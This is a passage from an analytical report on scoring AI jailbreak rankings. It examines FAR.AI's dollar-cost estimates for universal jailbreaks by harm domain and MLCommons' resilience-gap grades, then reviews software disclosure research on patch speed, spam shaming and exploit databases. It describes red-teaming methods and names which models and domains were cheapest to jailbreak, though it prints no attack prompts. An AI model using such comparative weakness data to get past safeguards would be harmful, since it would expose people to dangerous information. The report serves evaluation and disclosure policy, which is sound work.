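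### What to report when the search finds nothing

When no tested combination is universal, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then uses the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 combinations the limit is 0.3%, because if 0.3% of all combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

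The same rule applies to the replies that people checked. The labellers found no real jailbreak in 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7, so the true jailbreak rate for that mix of attacks was probably below 3%.

To turn the limit into a cost, FAR.AI sets *W* to 3. If a publisher tested a pool of 1,000 combinations and found none that worked, an attacker would expect to try at least 333. At a hypothetical price of $10 per combination, the publisher would report "more than $3,330". If the publisher tested 2,000 combinations and still found nothing, the figure would rise to $6,670, although the model was no safer. Such figures are comparable only if the searches were the same size.

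Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k", because the bound applies to the average attacker. Even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of that amount or less.

### How much the dollar figures can show

The appendix gives these estimates of what it costs to find a first universal jailbreak:

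| Domain | Grok 4.5, with a quick screen | Grok 4.5, without one | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a quick screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

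For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry would be "over $14,200".

Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by average cost, at $24. Measured by the cost of a first universal jailbreak, it was the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found any, at $206. Near-duplicates probably explain the reversal. If many of the cyber jailbreaks share the same few components, each one lowers the average, but the appendix formula discounts the repetition. A developer deciding which of Grok's domains to repair first would get opposite answers from the two measures.

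The models rank in the same order on both measures and in every variation FAR.AI tried. When it varied the length of the quick screen from 0 to 30 requests, Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. At each length, Gemini's median was 2.3 to 3.6 times Grok's. The order is therefore reliable, but the ratio is approximate, and the dollar amounts depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker works.

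The entry "over $14,200" marks the limit of what this test could measure, not a price. It is the same for all four models, and it stays the same when the attacker skips the quick screen, even though skipping it made Grok's other domains roughly five to seven times as expensive. A reader who took the entry for a price would conclude that Grok's biology safeguards are as good as Claude's, but the test shows only that the same search found nothing in either model.

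Grok and Gemini have a real defence in biology, at least against plain requests. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, filters on the developers' servers stopped more than 80% of them for Grok and at least 97% for Gemini before the model replied. The same filters stopped none of the explosives requests. Claude Fable 5's filters stopped every request in every domain.

The $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of developing a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, goes beyond what the technical report supports when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". Most of the random jailbreaks were universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

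The claim that costs differ "more than a hundredfold" also mixes the two measures, since it compares an average for Grok with a bound on the first jailbreak for Claude. If both numbers come from the appendix, the gap is at least 87-fold at Grok's median of $164. That is still very large, so a publisher can use consistent measures without weakening the point.

A score in dollars depends on what the developer charges per request, so a developer that halved its prices would halve its score without changing its safeguards. The score also leaves out the attacker's time and any accounts the developer shuts down. A publisher can avoid the price problem by also reporting the number of requests an attacker would need.

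### What the test leaves out

FAR.AI fixed all of its attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust the attack based on a model's replies until something works. These methods are too expensive to run across thousands of combinations, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore overstates the robustness of the top two models the most. Gleave said in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

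Single-message attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 2.19% of the time, the lowest rate in Cisco's comparison, but longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time. A publisher with a limited budget could run fixed attacks on every model, then run adaptive attacks only on the models that pass.

The judges also don't check whether a harmful answer is correct. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a way to consistently get harmful and accurate information, which is a stricter definition than FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's labellers, who were not specialists in the five domains, asked only whether a reply was specific enough for a specialist to assess, so a confident, detailed answer that was wrong would count as a success.

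Timm and colleagues reply that although earlier research found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, more recent work found that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. They add that it could hardly explain a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. This is a convincing defence of the ranking order, but it doesn't establish how dangerous Grok's answers were, which FAR.AI plans to assess in later versions.

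The July results also don't reflect later changes to safeguards or newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The July version of FAR.AI's test could not confirm this, because GPT-5.6 Sol already had the best possible result. Once the leading models all score zero, a ranking needs harder attacks to tell them apart.

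FAR.AI also sent no harmless requests, so its results don't show whether Claude Fable 5's filters are precise or merely strict. A filter that blocked every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain while making the model useless to chemists. The index from Artificial Analysis avoids this problem because it also penalises refusals of harmless requests. But a combined score doesn't show whether refusals of harmful or harmless requests have changed, so a publisher should print both rates.

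### How MLCommons scores instead

MLCommons measures how much worse a model behaves under attack and grades it against another model. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public test prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept the prompts that at least two models answered unsafely but most of the others answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in all. Each model under test received every prompt as written and in versions altered by jailbreaks.

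The judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply that fully endorses a crime but contains no useful information therefore counts against the model, whereas FAR.AI would ignore it. The broader definition suits a benchmark that covers hate and defamation, where the words themselves are harmful.

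The main figure for comparing models is the resilience gap, which is the share of safe replies to plain prompts minus the share under attack. In an invented example, one model gives 95% safe replies to plain prompts and 85% under attack, a gap of 10 points. Another gives 70% and 68%, a gap of 2 points. The second model has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe replies in both conditions. The gap isolates the effect of jailbreaks and should not be the only basis for choosing a model.

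Grades come from the violation rate itself. A model earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its replies are violations. The other grades depend on its rate divided by that of a reference model, which is the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts:

| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference model's | Example if the reference model's rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Up to half | 4% |
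| Good | Between half and one and a half times | 12% |
| Fair | From one and a half to just under three times | 20% |
| Poor | Three times or more | 35% |

A judge that is equally harsh on every model distorts relative grades less than absolute ones. But a relative grade can change when the reference model changes, even if the graded model stays the same. FAR.AI's 75% bar doesn't change with the reference model.

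On replies that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the violations as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as violations. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few violations and accepted more false alarms in exchange. FAR.AI's judges tend to make the opposite error, so FAR.AI's count is more likely to be too low and the MLCommons rates are more likely to be too high.

Still, those error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe replies, even a perfectly safe model would show a violation rate of about 38%, but the average rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than the typical reply, so nobody knows the judge's error rate on the published results. The labelled replies also came from only 15 prompts, and one person labelled all but 40 of the 859. Anyone running a ranking should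 have people label a random sample of replies from the same run that produces the scores, and should report the judge's error rates for each model separately.

MLCommons bars grading any model that helped create the attacks, since attacks tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. After the tests, the team discovered that one of the eight graded models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate one of the 11 attacks and choose the settings of others. Maple and colleagues kept the result but warned that the model's gap may be too large. They calculated that dropping the attack it helped generate would not change its grade.

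## Does publicity make vendors fix flaws faster? Evidence from software

Security researchers argued about publicizing software flaws long before anyone ranked AI models. In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw in a program usually told the vendor privately, or told CERT/CC, which kept the report quiet until a patch was ready. Many of them came to believe that vendors ignored private reports because a flaw that customers had never heard of did the vendor no harm. From 1993 they could post the details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, and they often included a working exploit. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, said that vendors acted only once their customers could see the problem, while opponents said that attackers could see it too. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay and argued that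 published exploits had helped the people who wrote that year's internet worms.

Disclosure deadlines became the compromise, with CERT/CC adopting a 45-day limit in 2000 and Project Zero starting with a 90-day limit in 2014. A deadline keeps the threat of publicity but gives the vendor time to avoid it. It also makes the effect of publicity harder to study, because a vendor that takes the threat seriously fixes the flaw before anything becomes public.

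### How fast vendors write patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known measurement. It compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final version, published in 2010, put the increase at nearly two and a half times.

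These figures describe the chance of a patch at any given moment, not the length of the wait. If a vendor has a 2% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, it has a 50% chance of patching it within about 34 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance by 137%, to 4.74%, that time falls to about 14 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that vendors found its analysis of each flaw useful. A ranking's publisher could therefore get faster repairs by sending developers good private reports, whatever it tells the public.

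The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, reached an apparently opposite result using data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had made available. It plotted the share of flaws still unpatched over time, with separate curves for flaws that were public and flaws that only the vendor knew about. The plot did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches.

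A plot like this doesn't account for differences between the flaws, and severity alone can make publicity appear to speed up or slow down fixes. Suppose vendors always fix severe flaws in 20 days and minor ones in 80, and publicity has no effect. If 70% of the publicised flaws are severe but only 30% of the private ones are, the publicised flaws take 38 days on average and the private ones take 62, so publicity seems to speed up fixes by 24 days. If finders instead tend to keep severe flaws private because they are dangerous, and the percentages swap, publicity seems to delay fixes by 24 days.

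Arora and colleagues controlled for severity, so their estimate deserves more weight than the plot. But a severity score can't capture everything that makes a vendor hurry. A large customer's complaint might both speed up the patch and bring the flaw to public attention. A finder might also publish because the vendor has said that a patch is nearly ready, in which case the coming patch caused the disclosure. Only random assignment removes these problems, and this study didn't assign disclosure at random.

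A more basic limitation is that publication on a list like Bugtraq often gave attackers the technical details. The vendor then had to hurry both because attacks might begin at any moment and because customers were watching. The result therefore applies more to publishing a working jailbreak than to publishing a model's rank.

In Project Zero's 2022 review of its own figures, Ryan Schoen reported that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93.4%) that the team sent them under a firm 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors clearly can work within 90 days, but there is no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline. The deadline stayed at 90 days throughout, so a change in its length can't explain the faster fixes. Vendors may have learned to take the team seriously, or may have become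 better at releasing patches.

### How fast users install them

A patch protects people only once they have installed it. Willis describes an earlier delay, which Project Zero calls the upstream patch gap. The maker of a phone's graphics chip may finish a patch for its driver, but the phone's manufacturer still has to build that patch into an update before the phone's owner can install it. A study that counts a flaw as fixed when the chip maker finishes its patch will miss most of this wait.

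Evidence about how quickly organizations install patches comes partly from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which publicly names flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA started the list in November 2021 and required federal civilian agencies to repair each listed flaw by a set date, at first usually within two weeks for recent flaws. Other organizations can follow the list voluntarily. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security from outside, reported a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, using different data, found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the listed flaws after patches became available.

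Both figures show that many systems stay open for weeks or months even after a government warning about active attacks. They don't show how much the list helps, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and organizations would have reason to fix those even without a list. Bitsight found that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organizations did. Everyone can read the list, but only the agencies have to follow it, so some of their extra speed probably comes from the legal duty.

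Repair times for office computers are a poor guide to repair times for hosted AI models, because fixes to hosted models require almost no installation. Those times are a better guide for open-weight models, where a safer release doesn't help until people replace their old copies.

### Naming the product but not the flaw

Project Zero's trial of early announcements is much closer to a ranking, because it names the affected product without telling attackers how to break it. The trial began on 29 July 2025 and covered flaws reported since 1 June. Big Sleep, a joint flaw-finding project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, adopted the same policy. Entries reveal very little about the flaw. For example, Google Project Zero's list for 3 November 2026 shows a report to Apple about its "Image Frameworks", filed on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

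The main aim was to close the upstream gap, not to shame the vendor. Willis hoped that a phone manufacturer would see a chip maker's name on the list, ask about the patch and prepare to ship it. He acknowledged that the policy might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors with nobody downstream, whose flaws only they could fix. He accepted this drawback because such vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

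The developer of a hosted model is in much the same position as those vendors, since nobody else can repair the model's safeguards. The trial's main benefit therefore applies only partly to hosted models. Businesses that build products on a hosted model can respond to a poor ranking by adding filters or changing suppliers, but they can't install a better version until the developer makes one.

The public record doesn't yet show whether the announcements made repairs faster. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* listed no open reports by 17 March 2026, so vendors or the team had closed every report filed under the trial in 2025. But a report also leaves the open list when it is marked "Won't Fix" or "Working as Intended", and vendors might have missed some deadlines before the reports were closed. Project Zero also announced every report, so there are no unannounced ones for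 comparison. In November 2026, fifteen months after the policy began, the team still called it a trial.

The record is relevant to the complaint that Google uses the list against competitors, which a reader, Ian McKellar, made in a comment under Schneier's post. McKellar also noted that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products, and thought that holding Google to the same standard as other vendors was critical to Project Zero's credibility. A publisher with a stake in the results is easier to trust when it reports its own failures on the same terms as everyone else's.

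The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, has published a similar list for much longer. The security company TippingPoint founded the programme in 2005, and Trend Micro later took it over. The programme's list of upcoming advisories gives the vendor's name, a severity score and the date of the report, but not the product. Vendors normally have 120 days to fix a flaw, after which the programme publishes an advisory even if no patch exists.

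Project Zero's list names the product but not the severity of the flaw, while the Zero Day Initiative's list gives the vendor and the severity but not the product. A large vendor may have hundreds of products, so the severity score is little help to an attacker. A jailbreak ranking reveals more than either list because it gives both the product and a measure of how weak it is.

The Zero Day Initiative's list also can't show whether early naming makes vendors fix flaws faster. Every report gets both a public entry and a deadline, so either one could have prompted a fast fix. Trend Micro, which runs the initiative, also has a commercial interest, because its customers receive protection against the reported flaws before the vendor's patch is ready.

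### Ranking organizations by their spam

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on spam. Criminals send most spam through computers they have infected, so a company whose network sends a lot of it probably has weak security. Outsiders can count the spam without the company's cooperation, much as they can test an AI model. A ranking based on those counts reveals which company has a problem and how bad it is, but not how to break into its computers.

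*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment on 7,919 US organizations. According to Brooks's University of Texas account, *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the researchers put the organizations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. They left one organization in each group alone. They emailed the second a private report with its spam volume, a partial list of the internet addresses responsible, and its rank among its peers. They sent the third a similar report and told it that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

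Over the next six months, the organizations that received private reports did no better than those that received nothing. Publicity had no noticeable effect on the smaller spammers either, but among organizations that learned their figures were public, the quarter that had sent the most spam cut it by a third.

This comes close to the fair test of publicity described at the start of the report, in which everyone receives the private warning and only some also face exposure. Because the researchers assigned the treatments at random, severity can't explain the result. The worst spammers would probably have improved a little anyway, since extreme scores tend to become less extreme by themselves, but that would have happened in all three groups.

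One weakness is that the effect appeared among the large spammers, not across the whole sample, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. But the worst quarter was an obvious place to look, since an organization that sends almost no spam has little to cut. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation than for an arbitrary subgroup. The experiment was also short and relied on one source of spam data. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, lists both as limitations, and four of its six authors had worked on the original experiment.

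Less spam doesn't necessarily mean better security. Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, told Brooks that some firms go straight to the infected machines and stop the spam, while others conclude that they probably have further problems and tighten all their security. Both kinds of firm would rise in the ranking, but only the second would be much harder to break into. Similarly, an AI developer would improve its score if it blocked the particular attacks a ranking uses but left the underlying weakness alone.

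An earlier study, *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013), tested a ranking that listed only the worst offenders. The researchers followed 1,718 networks in eight countries. Every month they published a list of the worst spammers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey on a website they promoted heavily there. They kept the same information private for four other countries with similar populations and spam problems. By comparing the changes in the two groups, they estimated that publication reduced outgoing spam by about 16%.

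This estimate is less reliable than the one from the US experiment. Tang and colleagues chose the four countries deliberately, and a new law or a police operation in one of them could have reduced spam at the same time. Although they measured 1,718 networks, they compared only eight countries, which makes such coincidences hard to rule out.

Tang and colleagues also found that the more spam the top spammer sent, the less likely other organizations were to reduce their own. They attribute this to social comparison, in which organizations judge themselves against their peers and a terrible worst performer makes the rest look acceptable. A jailbreak ranking could have the same effect. FAR.AI's average cost of $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro looks alarming beside the two models it could not break, but fairly respectable beside Grok 4.5's $58. If the publisher states what score would be adequate, developers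 have a target other than not being last.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the same idea on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They randomly chose half the firms to receive three emails between July and November 2017, each with the firm's record, its rank and a link to a public website. Outgoing spam from these firms fell significantly compared with spam from the other half, and in one of the data sources the fall was clear after each of the first two emails. However, no firm received a purely private report, so the experiment can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the spam.

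The emails also covered phishing sites, fake web pages that criminals use to steal passwords, hosted on each firm's network. The number of these sites didn't fall overall, and only firms that weren't internet providers or web hosts showed a weak sign of improvement. The same public index therefore led firms to fix one problem but largely leave the other, which is a reason to publish separate results for each domain instead of a single total.

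*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) supports the finding that private reports alone achieve little. It covers 129 organizations, 40 of which received private reports in March 2026. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems had gone, and the rate was the same whether or not an organization had received a report. A trade newspaper had meanwhile published a summary of the study, which might have prompted some of the other organizations to act. A publisher of rankings that counted repairs after its own announcement, without a comparison group, might take credit for many that would have happened anyway.

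Most of the harm from a company's spam falls on other people, so the company has little reason to spend money stopping it. AI developers are in a similar position, because the victims of a jailbroken model are seldom the developer's customers. Publicity can give companies a reason to act by damaging their reputation when they harm others. According to Brooks, technology firms and service organizations such as banks and hospitals responded most to publicity, and Whinston thought technology firms had a reputation for competence to protect.

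But that loss of reputation may be small. Tang and colleagues cite one study which found that companies' share prices fell significantly after news of a security breach only if someone had gained access to confidential data. Another study they cite found no significant long-term effect on share prices. A developer whose customers care mostly about a model's price and abilities might reasonably expect to lose little from a bad rank.

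Another difference is that many firms in the spam experiments may not have known their computers were infected, whereas large AI developers test their own models before release. Private reports did not change those firms' behavior, but a detailed jailbreak report could well be more useful to a security team already working on safeguards. How AI developers responded after their own models failed is better evidence on that question.

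### How long should the vendor have?

The benefit of faster repair has to be weighed against the harm to users, who are exposed between publication and the patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), models this tradeoff with two decision-makers. A body acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor knows the length of this grace period and decides when to release the patch. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it usually prefers to patch later than would be best for everyone, and a shorter grace period can make it patch sooner.

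A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. Rushed patches cost more, so suppose the vendor pays $3.6 million divided by the number of days the patch takes, which is $30,000 for 120 days or $90,000 for 40. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it independently, and $9,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses through refunds and lost customers.

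While the flaw is secret, each day of delay costs the vendor $250. Delay also makes the patch cheaper, but by a smaller amount each day, and the saving drops to $250 a day at day 120. A vendor under no pressure therefore patches on day 120. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs $2,250, and the daily saving falls to that amount on day 40. If the deadline falls between day 40 and day 120, the vendor releases the patch on the deadline.

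| Grace period | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Unlimited | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor three times as fast as permanent secrecy does, but it also triples the total cost. A study that measured only patch speed would therefore make immediate publication look best. The table also shows that a deadline 30 days longer than the best one adds $10,000, while one 30 days shorter adds $90,000.

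The grace period should be shorter if many attackers already know about the flaw, since secrecy then protects users less, and longer if a good repair takes a long time. A developer that rushes out a crude filter against a jailbreak, for example, may also block many harmless requests.

A ranking doesn't fit neatly into this model, because it reveals who is weak without revealing the attack. The example can be extended to cover that case. Suppose that naming the vendor on the first day raises users' losses only from $1,000 to $1,200 a day, and that the vendor also loses $700 a day in profits to competitors until it releases the patch. Each day of delay now costs the vendor $1,000, made up of those profits and $300 for its share of users' losses, so it patches on day 60. The patch costs $60,000 and users lose $72,000. The total of $132,000 is lower than the $150,000 under permanent secrecy.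 (The lost profits aren't in the total because competitors gain them.)

In this example, naming the vendor is worthwhile until it raises users' daily losses by slightly more than half. But the benefit depends on customers leaving. If the vendor loses no business, it patches on about day 110, and the total rises to roughly $164,000, more than if nobody had named it.

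## Do published flaws and exploits increase attacks? Evidence from software

The number of extra attacks that publicity causes depends on what it reveals. A jailbreak ranking usually reveals only which products are weak, but most of the research on attacks is about publishing technical details and exploits.

### Exploit databases and toolkits

The security training company OffSec runs Exploit-DB, a free public archive of exploits. Each entry gives code or instructions for attacking a particular flaw, and users often have to adapt the code before it works. Metasploit, a toolkit that the researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, takes less skill to use. The user picks a ready-made attack, called a module, enters the target's address and runs it. Many researchers now post their exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues,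 2023) counted 1,591 exploits that appeared on GitHub in 2022, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit.

Defenders use these collections to test their own systems and write rules that detect attacks. A hospital that has just patched a server can run the matching Metasploit module against it to check the patch. Criminals get the same code without having to write it.

Security researchers argued over this trade-off in March 2021, when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had already released a patch. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero believed that the benefits of sharing such tools outweighed the risks, though he thought it unfortunate that researchers can't share them with professionals without also sharing them with attackers. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, called the release of a complete attack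 reckless because more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched.

Ed Bellis of Kenna Security, a company that helped customers decide which flaws to patch first, wrote in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that attackers get a 47-day head start when an exploit appears before the patch. His claim is based on Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), which covered 473 flaws that attackers had used. Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when the exploit came before the patch. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) found that early exploits did not make companies fix flaws faster.

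That last finding is about customers installing patches, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that disclosure makes vendors write them sooner. Early exploits also may not have caused the whole delay, because a flaw whose exploit appears before the patch may be harder to fix.

### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers connected to the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so attacks are easy to recognise. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret in the early periods.

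Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. The researchers compared changes in attacks on public but unpatched flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per decoy per day.

This estimate contains a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the error lowers the estimate to about 0.25. The corrected estimate is still unreliable, because an average of successive changes depends only on the first and last periods, and the first-period figure for secret flaws, 2.38 attacks a day, has a standard error of 2.22.

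In a separate regression, which the error doesn't affect, the estimated increase is 0.11 attacks a day. This is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so it is weak evidence too. The study also can't separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of releasing an exploit. With its controls for individual flaws, the measure of exploit availability depends on a single flaw.

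Arora and colleagues also found that, among flaws that attackers used, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. They infer that patches help attackers write exploits, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. This is less of a risk for the developer of a hosted AI model, because attackers can test a new filter but can't read it.

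### Before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. Their employer, the security company Symantec, had records of files downloaded by 11 million computers. They took files known to exploit particular flaws and searched the records for each file's earliest appearance.

The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 for which no one had previously identified this early use. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a range of 19 days to 30 months according to eWeek. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

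The largest growth factors partly reflect how rare the early attacks were. For example, a rise from three attacks a week to 3,000 is a thousandfold increase. People who know about a secret flaw have a reason to use it sparingly, because heavy use would draw attention to it. Disclosure removes that reason and informs everyone else. The study is good evidence that secrecy doesn't stop attacks and that disclosure can greatly multiply them. It doesn't show how much disclosure increases attacks that use a typical flaw, because attackers already wanted all 18 of the flaws studied and knew how to use them.

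### Private and public disclosure

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, compared flaws bought by programmes such as the Zero Day Initiative with flaws that became public in other ways. Using two years of security alerts, they found that the programmes reduced the risk of exploitation and the number of attempts.

Ransbotham's thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), describes an earlier version of the research in more detail. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems, which scan network traffic for patterns typical of known attacks, at 960 client locations of the security company SecureWorks in 2006 and 2007. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws with full data. Flaws from the two programmes then operating, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, were less likely to come under attack in the first week, but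 just as likely to eventually. They also generated fewer alerts overall. The drop in attack volume is therefore better established than the drop in risk, which appears only in the later version.

Both results are observational. The programmes handled only 345 of the 13,249 flaws published in those two years, and they chose which ones to buy. Ransbotham controlled for the type of flaw, how hard it was to exploit and the damage it could do, but the flaws the programmes bought may have differed from the rest in other ways that matter to attackers.

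The thesis also found that attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw if a detection rule for it was available at disclosure. Ransbotham suggests that attackers learn about flaws by studying the rules. A simpler explanation is that security companies write rules first for the flaws they expect attackers to use.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with coordinated disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, especially when defenders were busy with many other newly disclosed flaws, but the total number of attacks was about the same. A paper from the same project, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slightly lower total under immediate disclosure.

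The attacks also ended sooner, so the total didn't rise. The research used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attackers move on when an attack stops working, so an early end suggests that defenders acted faster. They warn against concluding that coordinated disclosure is better.

Full disclosure raised the rate of attacks (*r* in the formula from the start of the report) and shortened the time they lasted (*T*), and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But the alerts count all attempts, including failed ones, and early attempts are more likely to reach an unpatched server. If 80% of servers are still unpatched in the first month and 30% in the fourth, a thousand attempts on random servers would reach 800 vulnerable ones in the first month but only 300 in the fourth. The same number of attacks could therefore do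 considerably more damage under full disclosure.

### How well an exploit predicts attacks

Most published flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them (4.2%). Half of those exploits appeared within two days of the flaw's publication, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 91 days. Because flaws and their exploits are often published so close together, it is hard to tell which attracts attackers.

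Researchers who build the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecast of which flaws attackers will use, have measured how closely exploits and attacks go together. For the first version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018:

| Flaws | Number | Attacked within a year |
|---|---|---|
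| All published flaws | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With an exploit in Exploit-DB | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit in a toolkit such as Metasploit | 283 | 37.1% |

Part of the difference exists because exploit writers and attackers favour the same flaws, such as those in widely used Microsoft products. After the statistical model adjusts for the vendor and some features of the flaw, the odds of attack are still about 4.5 times as high for flaws with a published exploit, and about 7.4 times as high for flaws with an exploit in a toolkit. For a flaw with a 3% chance of attack, a published exploit would raise the predicted chance to about 12%. These figures are useful for predicting attacks, but they don't show what would happen if someone withheld the exploit, because the model can't adjust for everything that makes a flaw attractive to attackers.

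Attackers often target flaws that have no public exploit. In the same figures, at least 450 of the 921 attacked flaws, roughly half, had no exploit in any of the collections the researchers searched.

*Expected Exploitability* (2021) reports a seemingly opposite conclusion from Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, that an exploit in Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of real attacks. Both findings can be true. Flaws with a published exploit are much more likely to be attacked, but more than 80% of the flaws in Exploit-DB went a year without a recorded attack.

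In the third version of EPSS, which covered 192,035 flaws, published exploits contributed more to the predictions than any other class of information. About 60% of the flaws with a Metasploit module drew attack activity in December 2022, but they made up only 15% of the flaws attacked that month. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors can't distinguish criminals from researchers trying out an exploit, though they doubt researchers account for much of the activity. Any such error is probably largest for flaws with public exploits, since those are the easiest to try.

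### What a name alone gives away

None of these studies measures what happens when the public learns only that a product is weak. Every flaw in the EPSS data has a public record that names the product and describes the problem. About 2.4% of the flaws without an exploit in Exploit-DB were attacked within a year, and attackers would have found some of those without the record. By this measure, publishing a product's name and a short description of its flaw rarely leads to an attack.

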